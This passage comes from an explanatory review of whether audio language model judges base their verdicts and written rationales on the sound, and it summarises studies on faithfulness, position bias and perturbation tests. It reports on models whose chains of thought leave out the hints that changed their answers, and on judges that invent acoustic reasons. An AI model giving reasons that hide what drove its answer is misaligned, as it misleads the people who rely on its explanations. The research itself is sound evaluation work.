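| SQ-LLM | A language model, with human annotators revising its drafts | The annotators' answers to a questionnaire about the recording | Reproducing the scores and texts, then high grades from a text model |
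| SageLM, for the voice | Mostly Qwen2.5-32B | The instruction, the text of both replies and the correct verdict, but no sound | Reproducing the verdict and the rationale |

For SpeechJudge, 69 annotators compared 99,000 pairs of recordings. They marked which voice was more natural and whether each had read its text correctly, so the dataset has human preferences but no human reasons for them. The reasons come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of the 1,000 benchmark pairs. The study's prompt for audio judges also tells them to consider prosody and intonation, pacing and rhythm, and articulation and clarity. A judge that works through this list will use those words about any recording, so the prompt can easily lead to stock vocabulary.

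SpeechJudge-GRM was then trained with reinforcement learning on pairs that Gemini had judged wrongly, with the human preference as the reward. It reached 77.2% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for SpeechJudge-BTRM, which was trained on the same data but gives only a score. Writing reasons may therefore make the verdicts more accurate, but the reasons could help as scratch work even if some of their statements about the sound are false.

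People had more to do with the rationales for SQ-LLM. Annotators filled in a form on eight aspects of each recording, such as distortion and speech rate, and a language model turned their answers into prose. The annotators then corrected the drafts. SQ-LLM learned to predict the aspect scores first and the final answer after them, so its verdict can at least depend on specific judgements about the sound. In the second stage Qwen3, a text model, graded each output against the information from the form:

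$$R = r_{\text{helpfulness}} + r_{\text{relevance}} + 2\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{detail}}$$

Each grade runs from 0 to 1, so the maximum is 4.5. Accuracy has the largest weight, but a rationale with an accuracy of 0.4 and full marks for everything else would still earn 3.3, or 73% of the maximum. Qwen3 can catch a claim of distortion in a recording that the annotators marked as clean, but not an invented breath if the form has nothing about breathing.

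SageLM is the clearest case of a judge learning to describe sound from a writer that had none. To make the training data, Ge and colleagues synthesised replies with the requested emotion, gender or cartoon voice, or with a wrong one, and derived the verdict from those settings. They then gave Qwen2.5-32B the verdict and the text and had it write the reason. (For requests that only implied an emotion, GPT-4o explained the implied emotion and a template supplied the tone of each reply.)

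Say the instruction was to sound happy and the first reply won. The second may have been sad, fearful, angry or neutral, but Qwen2.5-32B knew only that it had lost. If it wrote that the losing voice was "flat and lifeless", the recording might contain someone shouting. In these examples, once the words and the verdict are fixed, the voices have no further influence on the rationale:

$$P(\text{rationale} \mid \text{voices}, \text{words}, \text{verdict}) = P(\text{rationale} \mid \text{words}, \text{verdict})$$

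SageLM still needs the voices to work out which reply wins, and it does that well. It gave the right verdict on emotion 95.8% of the time, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before training. But it had no reason to learn that the description of a voice should depend on anything except who won. (These examples were a small part of its training, at 4,270 out of about 321,000. The rest concerned the content of the replies, with rationales that GPT-4 had written about text.)

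Ge and colleagues measured whether rationales agree with verdicts. In an early experiment, they trained a judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding only accurate scores and correct format. They read 100 of its outputs and found that the explanation contradicted the score in 39. They attribute this to the lack of supervision over the reasoning, which seems right. The same concern applies to any judge whose reward depends only on its verdict. The final SageLM learned from written rationales, and human evaluators found that 90.9% of its rationales matched the result.

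The two figures come from different tasks, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously. It is also expected given the training data, because a writer who already knows the verdict will nearly always give a reason that fits it. This agreement shows only that the rationale matches the verdict, so a judge could score 100% while describing voices that are not in the recording.

### Hearing pain in ordinary sentences

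A model can also reach a verdict that has no basis in the sound before it writes any reasons. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, October 2026) used recordings of 51 people. Most of the data came from sessions in which they held a hand in ice-cold water, or in warm water as a control. The speakers read neutral sentences that don't mention pain and also said their pain ratings aloud. Seven models had to decide whether each speaker was in pain, defined as a rating of 4 or more.

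The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on pain clips and on no-pain clips, so guessing gives 50%. When the speakers stated their ratings, the models scored between 89.1% and 99.7%. On the neutral sentences they scored between 48.1% and 50.2%. Even with 20 labelled examples from the same speaker, no model scored above 54.0%.

Most models answered "No pain" to nearly everything. OpenAI's gpt-realtime instead answered "Pain" for 85.0% of the no-pain clips, but only 6.3% of the time when it read the transcripts without the audio. Li and colleagues call this hallucinated pain. The model's balanced accuracy of 49.6% implies that it also answered "Pain" for about 84% of the clips with real pain. Its answers changed when it had the recordings, but the pain in the voice apparently had no effect. The change could come from something common to all the clips or from the different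 prompt.

The models answered with a letter, so the study contains no rationales. But asking gpt-realtime to explain those answers would mean asking it to describe pain in the voices of people who had reported little or none.

Li and colleagues then looked for where the evidence of pain in the voice is lost. The recordings contain it, though faintly. Of 88 acoustic measurements, 34 were clearly associated with pain, with loudness among the strongest, but a conventional classifier using all 88 reached only 65.7% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe on the first block of the audio encoder reached 74.1% on ten new speakers. Probe accuracy then declined through the encoder and the language model, while pain that speakers had stated in words became easier to detect. Kimi-Audio showed the same trend. The internals of gpt-realtime are not public, so its errors may have a different cause.

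Another test asked which of two clips was louder, higher in pitch and so on. The differences were so exaggerated that three listeners averaged 98.7%, but gpt-realtime scored between 42% and 57%, about the same as guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 93% and 100% on pitch, loudness and the balance of high and low frequencies, yet its balanced accuracy on pain was 50.0%.

The two models would therefore tend to give different kinds of bad reasons. If gpt-realtime gave a loud voice as its reason for answering "Pain", it would probably be inventing the loudness or inferring it from its own answer, unless its only trouble was with comparing two clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro could give the same reason and be right that the voice was loud, even though the loudness had no effect on its answer.

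Finally, Li and colleagues wrote the acoustic measurements into the prompt, with an explanation of each. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of two clips of the same speaker and sentence showed pain, its accuracy rose from 52.4% with the audio alone to 82.2% with the measurements added. With the measurements and no audio, it reached 89.4%. All six models that could take the test without audio did better that way than with both. (On single recordings of the neutral sentences, the measurements brought no meaningful gain.)

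Gemini 3.1 Pro can evidently connect loudness and pitch with pain when they are described in writing, though the explanations in the prompt may have helped. The same knowledge would let it write a convincing sentence about a loud, strained voice to justify an answer that the sound did not influence.

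## Testing reasons by changing the sound or the reasoning

When a model cites a strained voice as a reason for its judgment, researchers can't tell from the explanation alone whether the strain affected the answer. To find out, they have to run the model again, either with an edited recording to see whether the reasoning changes, or with the same recording and edited reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

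Both edits apply to models that write a chain of thought before they answer. If *x* is the recording, *q* the question, *c* the chain of thought and *a* the answer, then

$$P(a \mid x, q) = \sum_c P(c \mid x, q)\, P(a \mid x, q, c)$$

The first term in the sum is how the recording shapes the reasoning. The second is how the answer depends on the reasoning while the recording is still available. Testing one of these links doesn't test the other. For example, a model might write "a dog is barking" for every recording and then answer "dog". If we edit the reasoning to "a cat is meowing", the answer becomes "cat", so the answer depends completely on the reasoning. But if we swap in a recording of a cat, neither the reasoning nor the answer changes.

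### Tests developed on text models

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave text models example questions in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

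This kind of test catches omissions, where something changed the answer and the reasoning left it out. It doesn't show whether the reasoning that the model did write had any effect. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested that by editing the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of edit:

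- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer is already the same halfway through, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to it.
- **Inserted mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the original model continued from there.
- **Paraphrase.** Another model reworded the beginning, in case the exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss.
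- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether the extra computation alone was useful.

In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The model was evidently using the written reasoning to choose its answer.

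To summarise the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues use the area over a curve. If *m*(*f*) is the share of answers that match the original when a fraction *f* of the reasoning remains, then

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\, df$$

A score of 0 means the reasoning never changed the answer. If the match rate were 40% with no reasoning and rose in a straight line to 100%, the average would be 70% and the score 0.30. The model scored 0.44 on algebra word problems, where reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. It scored 0.02 on easy school science questions, where reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and filler didn't improve it.

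On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning first. If the same holds for audio judges, a stronger judge may depend less on its written reasons when a comparison is easy.

Neither outcome of these tests is conclusive. Lanham and colleagues point out that they could not independently observe how the model reached its answers, and that reasoning can be accurate even if it comes after the model has settled on an answer. Barez and colleagues add that a model may correct an error without saying so. For example, it might give the longest side of a triangle as 16 in one step, then use the correct value of 13 in a later one. An edit can also produce text that the model would never have written, so the answer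 may change because the input is strange rather than because the deleted step was important.

Later work tested newer models for omissions. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in prompts and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. The final answers are presumably much shorter, which may explain part of the difference, but anyone who sees only a judge's final rationale is still less likely to see the hint mentioned.

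### Silence, noise and a misleading voice

Mousavi and colleagues applied both kinds of edit to audio. They had Qwen2.5-Omni and the reasoning version of Audio Flamingo 3 reason step by step about questions from MMAU, MMAR and SAKURA, a benchmark about animal sounds and the language, gender and emotion of speakers. Then they changed the recordings and asked again. A text model, Mistral Small 3.1, rated how closely the new reasoning matched the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning).

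One edit added white noise. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{power of the recording}}{\text{power of the noise}}$$

so at 20 dB the recording has 100 times the power of the noise, and at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the power of the recording. The models did about as well as before until the two were equally strong (0 dB), and then got much worse. Another edit silenced scattered pieces of each clip. Here performance held up until about 60% of the clip was gone.

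In the third edit, a synthetic voice spoke an answer several times over the clip, at about the same power as the original sound or less. The table shows how similar the reasoning was before and after some of these edits.

| Change to the recording | Audio Flamingo 3, animals | Qwen2.5-Omni, animals | Audio Flamingo 3, gender | Qwen2.5-Omni, gender | Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
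| Faint noise (20 dB) | 4.41 | 4.58 | 3.76 | 3.93 | 4.44 | 4.33 |
| Overwhelming noise (−20 dB) | 2.89 | 2.45 | 3.17 | 2.70 | 3.57 | 3.22 |
| Complete silence | 3.01 | 2.35 | 2.87 | 2.95 | 3.65 | 3.39 |
| Voice gives the right answer | 4.25 | 4.46 | 3.59 | 3.23 | not tested | not tested |
| Voice gives a wrong answer | 3.04 | 3.56 | 3.32 | 2.92 | not tested | not tested |

Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25% when the voice gave a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-Omni was somewhat more robust. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on language than on the underlying sound, which would be text bias.

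That is probably part of it, but the voice also covers some of the animal sound. A control voice reading something irrelevant would have shown how much of the drop comes from this masking. A person who heard someone repeat "cat" over a barking dog might also wonder which sound the question was about.

Whether the explanation is faithful depends on what the model wrote about the voice. "A speaker says it is a cat" would be a poor reason for answering "cat", but it would be faithful because it identifies what determined the answer. "I hear soft meowing" would be invented. Mousavi and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning mentioned the voice, so this part of the experiment shows that the answers changed, but not whether the stated reasons left out the cause.

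The researchers also tested questions that require both speech and background sound, silencing one or the other. They conclude that the models rely heavily on speech, yet scores were lower when the background was silenced than when the speech was. They attribute this to models inventing details from speech more easily than they work them out from background sounds. Another possibility is that the models had been using the background and did worse without it.

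### What similar reasoning can show

Mousavi and colleagues treat Audio Flamingo 3's score of 3.65 on silent MMAU clips as a sign of invented reasoning. They consider Qwen2.5-Omni better grounded because it often wrote that it couldn't hear anything. This difference in behaviour is real, but the scores reflect it unevenly. Qwen2.5-Omni scored well below Audio Flamingo 3 on animal sounds (2.35 compared with 3.01), but only 0.26 below it on MMAU and slightly above it on gender.

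The similarity could also come from the question. On the MMAU question about the source of the "moo sound", a model can reason that cows moo whether or not it has the recording, so the two chains could score 5 for similarity without either describing a sound. This could happen often on MMAU, where Foo and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3 could answer 60.9% of the questions with no audio. Both models' reasoning about silent clips also scored highest on MMAU, which fits this explanation.

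A high score suggests that much of the original reasoning didn't depend on the recording, but it doesn't show that the model invented a sound. Counting the sounds that a model claims to hear in a silent clip would measure invention better, because every such claim is false.

The scale also makes the number harder to interpret. If 1 means contradictory, two unrelated reasoning chains would presumably score higher than 1. Noise with a hundredth of the recording's power was enough to lower Audio Flamingo 3's score on gender to 3.76, so the range between "unrelated" and "practically the same recording" may be quite narrow. Comparing the model's reasoning about the same question for two different recordings would give a baseline for the similarity that the question alone produces.

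Similarity may be a poor guide to influence. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features that text models used when answering directly and when answering after reasoning, then removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. When overlap and effect were each split at the median, high overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only about 8%, from roughly 50% to 54%. These were features inside text models rather than sentences about sound, but in both cases two things can look alike without one showing what drove the answer.

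### How much depends on the scorer

A single language model produced all of these similarity scores, and Mousavi and colleagues don't report checking them against scores from people or a second model. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter, though for text models and a different task. Young took 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer and used three automatic classifiers to judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

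Three methods of checking the same texts gave different rates of acknowledgement. A set of 38 search patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases the patterns had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to look for hints that served as a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7% of cases.

The panel system and Claude agreed on 73.1% of cases, which sounds respectable. But two classifiers that say "yes" this often will agree a lot by chance. If their decisions were independent, they would agree

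$$0.826 \times 0.697 + 0.174 \times 0.303 \approx 62.8\%$$

of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.731 - 0.628}{1 - 0.628} \approx 0.28$$

For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, kappa was only 0.06. The panel system found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases and Claude in 53.9%. In a typical chain, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and also arrives at B. The panel system counts that mention as an acknowledgement, while Claude treats it as incidental because the chemistry seems to support the answer on its own. Young considers both readings defensible, and without human labels the study can't show which classifier is better.

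Model rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B placing first of the 12 models under the panel system and seventh under Claude. This makes comparisons between papers risky and the small gaps between Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni look less reliable. Comparing the meaning of two texts may be easier than deciding whether a hint was a reason, so Mistral could well be more reliable than Young's classifiers, but confirming that would require a second scorer or a sample of human ratings.

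### When answers follow edited reasoning

Mousavi and colleagues then left the recordings unchanged and edited the reasoning in the same four ways as Lanham and colleagues, with "lorem ipsum" as the filler. As they cut more of the reasoning, added mistakes or replaced more of it with filler, both models gave their original answers less often. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't give the exact numbers. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the answers are generally faithful to the reasoning.

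The edits show that the answer depends on the reasoning, but perhaps only on its last line. A chain of thought usually ends by stating the answer. If it ends with "so this must be a dog", the model can copy that line and ignore everything before it. Truncation removes that line first, so the answer might change only because the model no longer has a stated answer to copy.

The same problem affects the paraphrases. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each chain and had the model write the rest, because a paraphrase of the whole chain would still state the answer and so lead the model to it. Mousavi and colleagues describe rewording the chain, apparently including its conclusion. If so, one would expect near-perfect consistency whether or not the model used the steps.

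It would also help to know how often the models give the same answer with no reasoning at all. Mousavi and colleagues say that an answer that stays the same despite the filler would suggest that the extra computation helps. But the model could equally have got the answer straight from the recording, without needing the reasoning or the extra computation. If the answer changes, the cause may be that several lines of fake Latin are unusual in the middle of an argument, as Barez and colleagues would warn.

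Even if a model's answers follow its reasoning, the reasoning can still be false, like the invented breath in the museum example. In that case, the more the reasoning influences the verdict, the more it harms accuracy.

### Removing one sound from a mixture

Silencing a whole clip is a blunt test because it removes everything the model might have used. Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, removed one sound at a time. They built mixtures from short recordings of everyday sounds, so they could leave out a dog or a car horn exactly, without the traces that audio-editing software can leave behind. They then asked eight open models whether a particular sound was present, and computed a margin from the two possible answers:

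$$M = \log P(\text{present}) - \log P(\text{absent})$$

A margin above zero means the model's answer is that the sound is present. In one mixture, a door creaks while someone walks, and Qwen3-Omni-30B is asked whether there is a creaking door.

| Version of the clip | Is the door there? | Margin | Odds of "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door and footsteps | Yes | 3.63 | 38 to 1 |
| Door removed, footsteps only | No | 2.87 | 18 to 1 |
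| Footsteps removed, door only | Yes | 0.88 | 2.4 to 1 |

The original answer is correct. Removing the door lowers the margin by about 0.75, and removing the footsteps lowers it by 2.75, so the model is more confident that it hears a door when there are only footsteps than when there is only a door. A researcher who tested only the door's removal would miss this and conclude that the model was using the door.

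Perhaps the model is just too ready to say "present", and a stricter threshold would fix that. Suppose it had to exceed some threshold τ before answering "present". To reject the clip with only footsteps, τ would have to be at least 2.87. To accept the clip with only the door, τ would have to be below 0.88. No number is both. Zhang and colleagues express this as

$$H = \min(\text{margins with the sound}) - \text{margin without the sound}$$

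which is 0.88 − 2.87, or about −2, in this case. Whenever *H* is zero or negative, no single threshold can sort all versions of the clip correctly.

This happened in 6.3% of the 18,911 correct answers, across 3,456 mixtures. The rates ranged from 3.2% to 15.6%, with 3.5% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 4.9% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. In 3.6% of the correct answers, removing the sound in question didn't lower the margin. In the other 2.7%, as with the door, removing the sound lowered the margin, but removing another sound lowered it at least as much.

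These failures are worth finding but rare, at 6.3%. If the margins fell in random order, mixtures of two sounds would fail two-thirds of the time and mixtures of three sounds three-quarters of the time. The models are clearly responding to the right sound in most cases, so it would be wrong to claim that they generally ignore the audio.

In the same data, the models still answered "present" in 27.3% of cases after Zhang and colleagues removed the sound. A threshold could separate most of these cases from the clips that do contain the sound, but each mixture might need its own threshold, and an engineer can't choose it without already knowing what is in the clip. The 27.3% figure is therefore the relevant one for someone who relies on the model's answers, while the 6.3% figure is more useful for finding cases where the model's evidence is in the wrong order.

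Failures became more common as the other sounds got louder. Among mixtures that a model got right at every level, the failure rate rose from 4.9% when the queried sound was 5 dB stronger than the others to 8.4% when it was 5 dB weaker. Failures were also concentrated in certain sound categories, with a rate of 22.3% in the worst fifth of categories and 0.8% in the best fifth. Adding a second competing sound raised the rate from 4.0% to 8.3%, partly because each extra sound adds a comparison that can fail. When the researchers counted only one of the two competitors, the rate was 6.5%.

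The models answered with a letter and gave no reasons. The same mixtures could test reasons, though. If a model writes "the slow creak of a hinge" and still writes it after the researchers remove the door, the creak in the sentence didn't come from the door. This is harder with ordinary recordings, which rarely come as separate tracks, and with a cue like a hesitant tone, which can't be lifted out of the voice. (For judges, researchers use counterfactual pairs instead.)

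### Locating the evidence in time

Even without separate tracks, researchers can silence part of a recording and see how the answer changes. In *TRACE* (unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' removal test of the same name), Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether a model bases its answer on the right moment. They synthesised 1,000 ten-second scenes, each with up to three kinds of sound at known times, plus 3,000 altered versions. The questions ask whether a sound occurs, how often, and in what order.

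They divide a clip into 20 windows of half a second and estimate how much each window contributed to the answer. Silencing one window at a time isn't enough, because two windows may matter only together. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves this by averaging a window's contribution over different orders of adding the windows:

$$\phi_i = \text{average over orders of } \left[ m(\text{earlier windows and } i) - m(\text{earlier windows}) \right]$$

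where *m* is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Take an invented clip with two windows. The score is 0 with both silent, 1 with only the first, 0 with only the second, and 3 with both. If we add the first window first, it contributes 1 and the second contributes 2. In the other order, the second contributes 0 and the first contributes 3. The averages are 2 for the first window and 1 for the second, which add up to the full score of 3.

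Plotting these values along the clip gives a heat map. To avoid judging heat maps by eye, Morais and colleagues compare them with the true time of the sound in question:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{share of attribution during the sound}}{\text{share of the clip that the sound occupies}}$$

If a bark takes up 15% of the clip and gets 30% of the attribution, its density is 2. Attribution spread evenly over the clip gives a density of 1. An answer counts as grounded here if the density is above 1, which is a different use of the word from a grounded rationale.

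All five models, including Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, concentrated more attribution on the relevant sound than its length would predict. The average share of attribution on that sound was similar across models, from 0.26 to 0.31, while their accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 78.4%. Between 67% and 73% of their wrong answers passed the density test. Morais and colleagues conclude that models usually find the relevant sound and then misinterpret it.

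That conclusion needs a comparison with the answers overall. Based on the paper's figures, between 69% and 73% of all answers passed the test, so wrong answers passed almost as often. For Qwen3-Omni-30B, the two rates were 72.4% and 72.5%. Random attributions would also pass fairly often, perhaps close to half the time, since their density would vary around 1. Finding the right moment may not be the bottleneck, or the pass mark may be too crude to separate right answers from wrong ones. A finer analysis of the same data slightly favours the second explanation. In every model, the odds of a correct answer were higher when more of the attribution fell on the relevant sound, but only by 6% to 34% for each increase of 0.1 in its share.

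Editing the scenes is more revealing because it tests the answers directly. When an edit changed the correct answer, Qwen3-Omni-30B changed its answer 45.9% of the time and Audio Flamingo Next only 22.8%. When an edit shouldn't have mattered, such as a different background, the models still changed 9% to 20% of their answers. These edits shifted the attribution on the relevant sound by only about 0.1 on average.

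Morais and colleagues describe attribution as a diagnostic, not a causal account of the model's reasoning. Their values are rough, based on only four or five orderings of the windows per clip, so they draw conclusions from thousands of clips rather than from single heat maps. They also warn that the results may depend on the length of the windows and on using silence as the replacement. A model may react to the abrupt half-second gap itself. The paper also defines the sign of the attribution for "no" answers in two different ways, which makes it hard to interpret the claim that, in 24% to 39% of cases, the model found the right sound but took it as evidence for the wrong answer.

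Even a perfect heat map would show only when the evidence occurred, not what the model took it to be. In one example, a scene contains a clock and a camera, both of which click. Some models put high attribution on the clock, especially when they answered wrongly. The map doesn't show whether a model recognised the clock or mistook it for the camera. It also can't separate the properties of a sound, because silencing a word removes its pitch, its loudness and the word itself together.

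Reasons about a voice are harder to test when they describe the whole clip. Suppose a judge gives "she speaks slowly throughout" as its reason. The slow pace occupies 100% of the clip and so receives 100% of the attribution, which makes the density exactly 1 whether or not the pace affected the verdict. Testing that reason requires changing the pace while keeping the rest of the voice the same.

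## Whether a judge's verdict depends on the recording

A reason like "she speaks too slowly" can be faithful only if the sound affected the verdict. An engineer therefore needs to know whether the verdict depended on the recording before asking which part of the recording belonged in the rationale. Researchers typically report how well the judge agrees with people instead of whether its verdicts depend on the recording.

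### What agreement with people measures

*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, as judges to compare spoken replies from different systems. It then checked whether the resulting rankings of the systems matched rankings based on human votes. The study was first released in July 2025, and the conference version followed in March 2026.

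In one test, the researchers converted written chatbot replies that people had already voted on into speech, using randomly chosen voices. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.90 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's at 0.81. But the voters had only read the replies, and the prompt told the judges to ignore the voice, so a model that transcribed each reply and ignored the sound could do well on this test. Even when the researchers added white noise almost as strong as the speech, GPT-4o-Audio kept between 73% and 93% of its verdicts, depending on the kind of verdict. The noise must have changed how every voice sounded, but it apparently left enough of the words intact.

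Their other test, SpeakBench, depends more on the voice. Its 82 spoken instructions include telling a bedtime story in a whisper and counting down from ten at a quickening pace. People gave 508 verdicts on pairs of replies from 13 systems. With a single prompt, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's at 0.85, and the majority vote over three prompts raised Gemini's to the 0.91 mentioned earlier. These are Spearman correlations, which depend only on the order of the systems:

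$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a system's place in the two rankings and *n* is the number of systems. With 13 systems, 0.91 means that the squared differences add up to 32. That would happen if eight systems were each two places away from where people put them.

A ranking like this can be accurate even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 70% of comparisons, and a judge agrees with them only 60% of the time, with its errors falling at random. System A then wins

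$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$$

of the judge's comparisons, so with enough of them the judge still ranks A first. But a rationale explains a single verdict, and 40% of this judge's verdicts are wrong. The words probably help with the ranking too, since a system that misunderstands the instruction will lose many comparisons whatever its voice is like.

GPT-4o-Audio did much worse on single comparisons of sound. It was close to guessing on pronunciation and speaking rate when the two clips were in separate files. Joining the clips into one file and adding four solved examples raised its accuracy on pronunciation to 66.5%, close to the 69.5% that two human annotators achieved. On speaking rate, the same changes brought its accuracy to only 55.3%, compared with 77.8% for the annotators.

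Judges also favour longer replies. Manakul and colleagues looked at pairs of replies that human voters had called a tie and that differed in length by at least five tokens. GPT-4o-Audio chose the longer reply 49.3% of the time and the shorter one 37.9% of the time, although the prompt told it not to let length influence its verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer one 44.7% of the time and the shorter one 34.6%. This bias has little effect on the correlations with human judgments, because ties make up only about 20% of the data and no system consistently benefits. Agreement with people can therefore stay high even when length affects some individual verdicts.

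### Choosing by position

In the museum example, the engineer swapped the two clips to rule out a bias toward whichever came first. Real judges do show position bias. When GPT-4o-Audio was asked which of two clips sounded more natural, it chose the first clip in both orders for 33.5% of the pairs and the second in both orders for 5.0%. When it was asked which speaker was faster, it chose the second in both orders for 49.2% and the first in both orders for 1.1%. In each of these cases, the verdict moved to the other recording when the order changed. The bias was stronger for pairs that people had rated as similar in naturalness, as one would expect if the model relies on position when it can't detect a clear difference.

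In July 2026, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested six newer judges for this and other shortcuts. They define the position-lock rate as

$$\ell = \frac{\text{pairs for which the judge picks the same position in both orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Gemini 3 Flash compared 60 pairs of synthetic voices, hearing each pair in both orders. The human naturalness ratings of the two voices in each pair differed by at least one point. The model picked the same position both times for about 25 pairs, a position-lock rate of 0.42.

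A judge that flipped a coin every time would have a rate of 0.5, so 0.42 could look like guessing. The other figure that Park and colleagues report, the share of all verdicts that pick the better clip, shows that it isn't. For Gemini 3 Flash this was 0.69. Every locked pair contributes one right verdict and one wrong one, so if *a* is its accuracy on the pairs where it stuck with the same clip,

$$0.42 \times 0.5 + 0.58 \times a = 0.69$$

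and *a* is about 0.83. The judge was therefore using the recordings for many pairs. GPT-Audio (gpt-audio-1.5) had a position-lock rate of 0.76 on the same pairs, and the same sum gives an accuracy of only about 0.58 on the rest.

Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had a position-lock rate of 1.00 on all four kinds of comparison in the study. Its verdict didn't depend on the recordings even when one clip was clean and the other was a copy with noise as strong as the voice, a difference almost anyone would hear. Audio Flamingo 3 also had a rate of 1.00 on that comparison, but when it had to pick an angry voice over a neutral one, its rate fell to 0.10 and it was right 95% of the time. A judge's position-lock rate on one question is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

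Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's verdicts depended on the sound, but in the wrong direction. On the clean and noisy clips, its position-lock rate was only 0.38, yet it picked the clean clip in just 26% of its verdicts. By the calculation above, when it chose the same clip in both orders, it chose the clean one only about 11% of the time.

The results also depend on how the clips are passed to the model. For the results so far, Park and colleagues joined the clips into one file with a short tone between them. When they passed the clips separately, GPT-Audio's rate on naturalness fell from 0.76 to 0.42, but it still picked the better clip only about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash's rate worsened from 0.17 to 1.00 on one task, choosing which of two clips had the same speaker as a third. Such a complete change may come from how the model labels separate files rather than from what it can hear.

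### The same words in two voices

To test whether a judge uses the voice, researchers have to change the voice and keep the words the same. Swapping the order of the replies can't reveal text bias, because a judge that only compares transcripts will pick the same reply in both orders and look consistent.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama did this in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (August 2026). They took 189 sentences that a person might say in several moods and had a speech synthesiser say each one in two contrasting moods, such as angry and sad or surprised and neutral. They used synthetic speech because they found that the actors in existing recordings often failed to make the emotion clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a reply to suit each mood without naming it, and another synthesiser spoke the replies.

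In the pointwise test, the judge hears one version of the sentence and both replies, and picks the reply that fits. A judge that follows only the words will pick the same reply for both versions, and so be right exactly half the time. In the pairwise test, the judge hears both versions and both replies, and matches each reply to a version. When instructed to focus only on tone of voice, Gemini 3 Pro was right 91.0% of the time in the pairwise test but 65.3% in the pointwise test. Without that instruction, it scored 84.3% and 55.2%.

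Miller and colleagues conclude that the judge can tell the voices apart but doesn't reliably use the difference when it hears only one of them. The pairwise test is easier for two other reasons, though. It gives the judge two recordings to go on, so random errors matter less. If noise of this kind were the only problem, a judge with 65.3% accuracy on one recording would reach

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.653)\right) \approx 71\%$$

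on two, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That leaves 20 points of the gap unexplained.

The pairwise test also cancels out any general preference for one of the replies. When the invented model was given cheerful words, the voice moved its score between 4 and 2 without changing its answer. If a preference for one reply shifts the score as those words did, the judge picks that reply for both voices in the pointwise test and is right half the time. In the pairwise test, it can compare the two scores and match every pair correctly.

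Miller and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the quality of the replies and concluded that they were balanced. But the two replies in a typical pair differed by a full point on a scale from 1 to 5, on both relevance and naturalness, so a preference for one reply is still a plausible cause of part of the gap.

### Three probes and eight outcomes

To find out why a judge chose wrongly in the pointwise test, Miller and colleagues test each item in three ways:

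- The perception probe plays the recording and asks which of two emotions it expresses.
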